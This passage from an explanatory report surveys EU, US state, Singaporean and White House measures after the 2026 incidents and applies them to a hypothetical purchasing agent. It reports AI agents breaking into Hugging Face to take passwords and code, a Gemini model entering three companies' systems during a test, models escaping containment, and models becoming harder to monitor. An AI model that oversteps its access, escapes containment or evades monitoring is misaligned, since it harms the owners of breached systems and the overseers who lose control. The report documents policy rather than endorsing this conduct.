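The duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them.

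In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are legally binding and that misleading answers can lead to fines. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but in October, according to *KI-Angriffe*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests.

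*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The security requests covered whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission had further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

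Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states this explicitly in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the known incidents happened during tests, and whether the Act covers such tests matters to more companies than these two. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies'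 systems during a test.

Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the Act's lead negotiators, say its exemption for pre-market testing leaves Europeans unprotected. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman replies that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act's wording gives some support to both sides, because despite the exemption it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks strongest for a model already on sale and weakest for one its developer never meant to release, like one of the two in the Hugging Face attack.

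Enforcement also requires staff and access. The AI Office has about 125 employees, and the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. In an open letter in November, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use these powers fully. They pointed out that the strictest duties still depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.

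### American state laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so binding rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took extremely large amounts of computing power to train. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement is well targeted because most of the serious incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests.

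SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when agents took passwords and code from Hugging Face, so that attack would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to the largest developers, but requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its safety plan, which readers can't tell from the published plan alone.

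On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could make them more careful, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it places no duties on the thousands of businesses that deploy agents.

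Lawmakers had good reasons to concentrate on large developers. There are few of them, they can afford to comply, and they supply the models behind many other products. But the vendor decides whether an agent can make payments without approval, and none of these American measures affects that decision.

### The purchasing agent on the day before its first order

Suppose the bookkeeping vendor launched its purchasing agent on 7 December 2026, using one of the most advanced models.

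If the vendor and the workshop were in the EU, the model's developer would already have had to test the model and assess major risks. Buying varnish is not a high-risk use, so the vendor's main duty under the AI Act would be to make sure that people who received the agent's e-mails could tell they were dealing with AI. Data protection law would require suitable security and a contract between the vendor and the workshop about the personal data in the mailbox. European payment law, which predates AI agents, might require the vendor or a partner to hold a licence before starting payments from the workshop's bank account. None of these rules specifically requires a test against forged invoices or a log of the agent's reasons for choosing a supplier.

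The workshop could also take on new legal duties by accident, since a furniture business with a dozen employees is unlikely to know the rules. If the owner had the agent rank job applicants after December 2027, the workshop would have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and could then count as the provider, with the duties that normally fall on the vendor. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the vendor would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk uses.

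Singapore's framework would advise the vendor to limit the agent's access to the bank account, require approval for large or irreversible payments, test the agent on realistic tasks and release it gradually. It would also advise the workshop to train whoever supervised the agent. This is the most useful of the three lists for preventing the forged-invoice fraud, but the vendor could launch without doing any of it if it complied with ordinary laws, such as those on personal data.

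New York's RAISE Act would have required nothing on 7 December. From January, it would require the model's developer to publish a safety plan, but the vendor and the workshop would still have no duties under the Act. Laws against fraud and misleading advertising would apply, as they do to any product.

The overpayment fault described earlier would probably not count as a reportable AI incident in any of the three places. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Occasional losses of $40 fall far below that, even if thousands of firms suffer them.

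Firms in regulated industries face more oversight. A bank that used a similar agent would still have to answer to its supervisor for what the agent did. But Reed and colleagues examined British rules for finance, data protection and online platforms alongside the AI Act, and concluded that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. A 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator also found that when AI makes the decisions, the regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible or whether anyone had meaningful control.

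### Plans before the summer of 2026 and responses after it

Governments had planned most of these measures before the incidents became public. The EU had set the start date for enforcement two years earlier. By May, Singapore, the United States and China had published their agent documents or begun their programmes, and New York had already passed the RAISE Act. Europe, meanwhile, was moving towards giving companies more time. On 29 June, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the Council gave final approval to delaying the high-risk duties.

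The responses after July focused much more on how developers test and contain their models than on agents themselves. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. In November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as one possible subject for its future work. By early December, neither these steps nor the White House accord had created a new legal duty for agents.

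The EU had already passed its law when agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the Commission could send binding questions within seven weeks. The White House obtained promises that it cannot enforce. This is evidence for having powers ready before they are needed, but it does not show that the powers prevent harm, since the developers' duties already existed when the attack happened.

According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Virkkunen has argued that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Any EU proceedings may matter sooner than a global agreement. If the Commission opens them and the companies contest its authority over tests, the EU's courts could eventually have to decide how far the research exemption goes.
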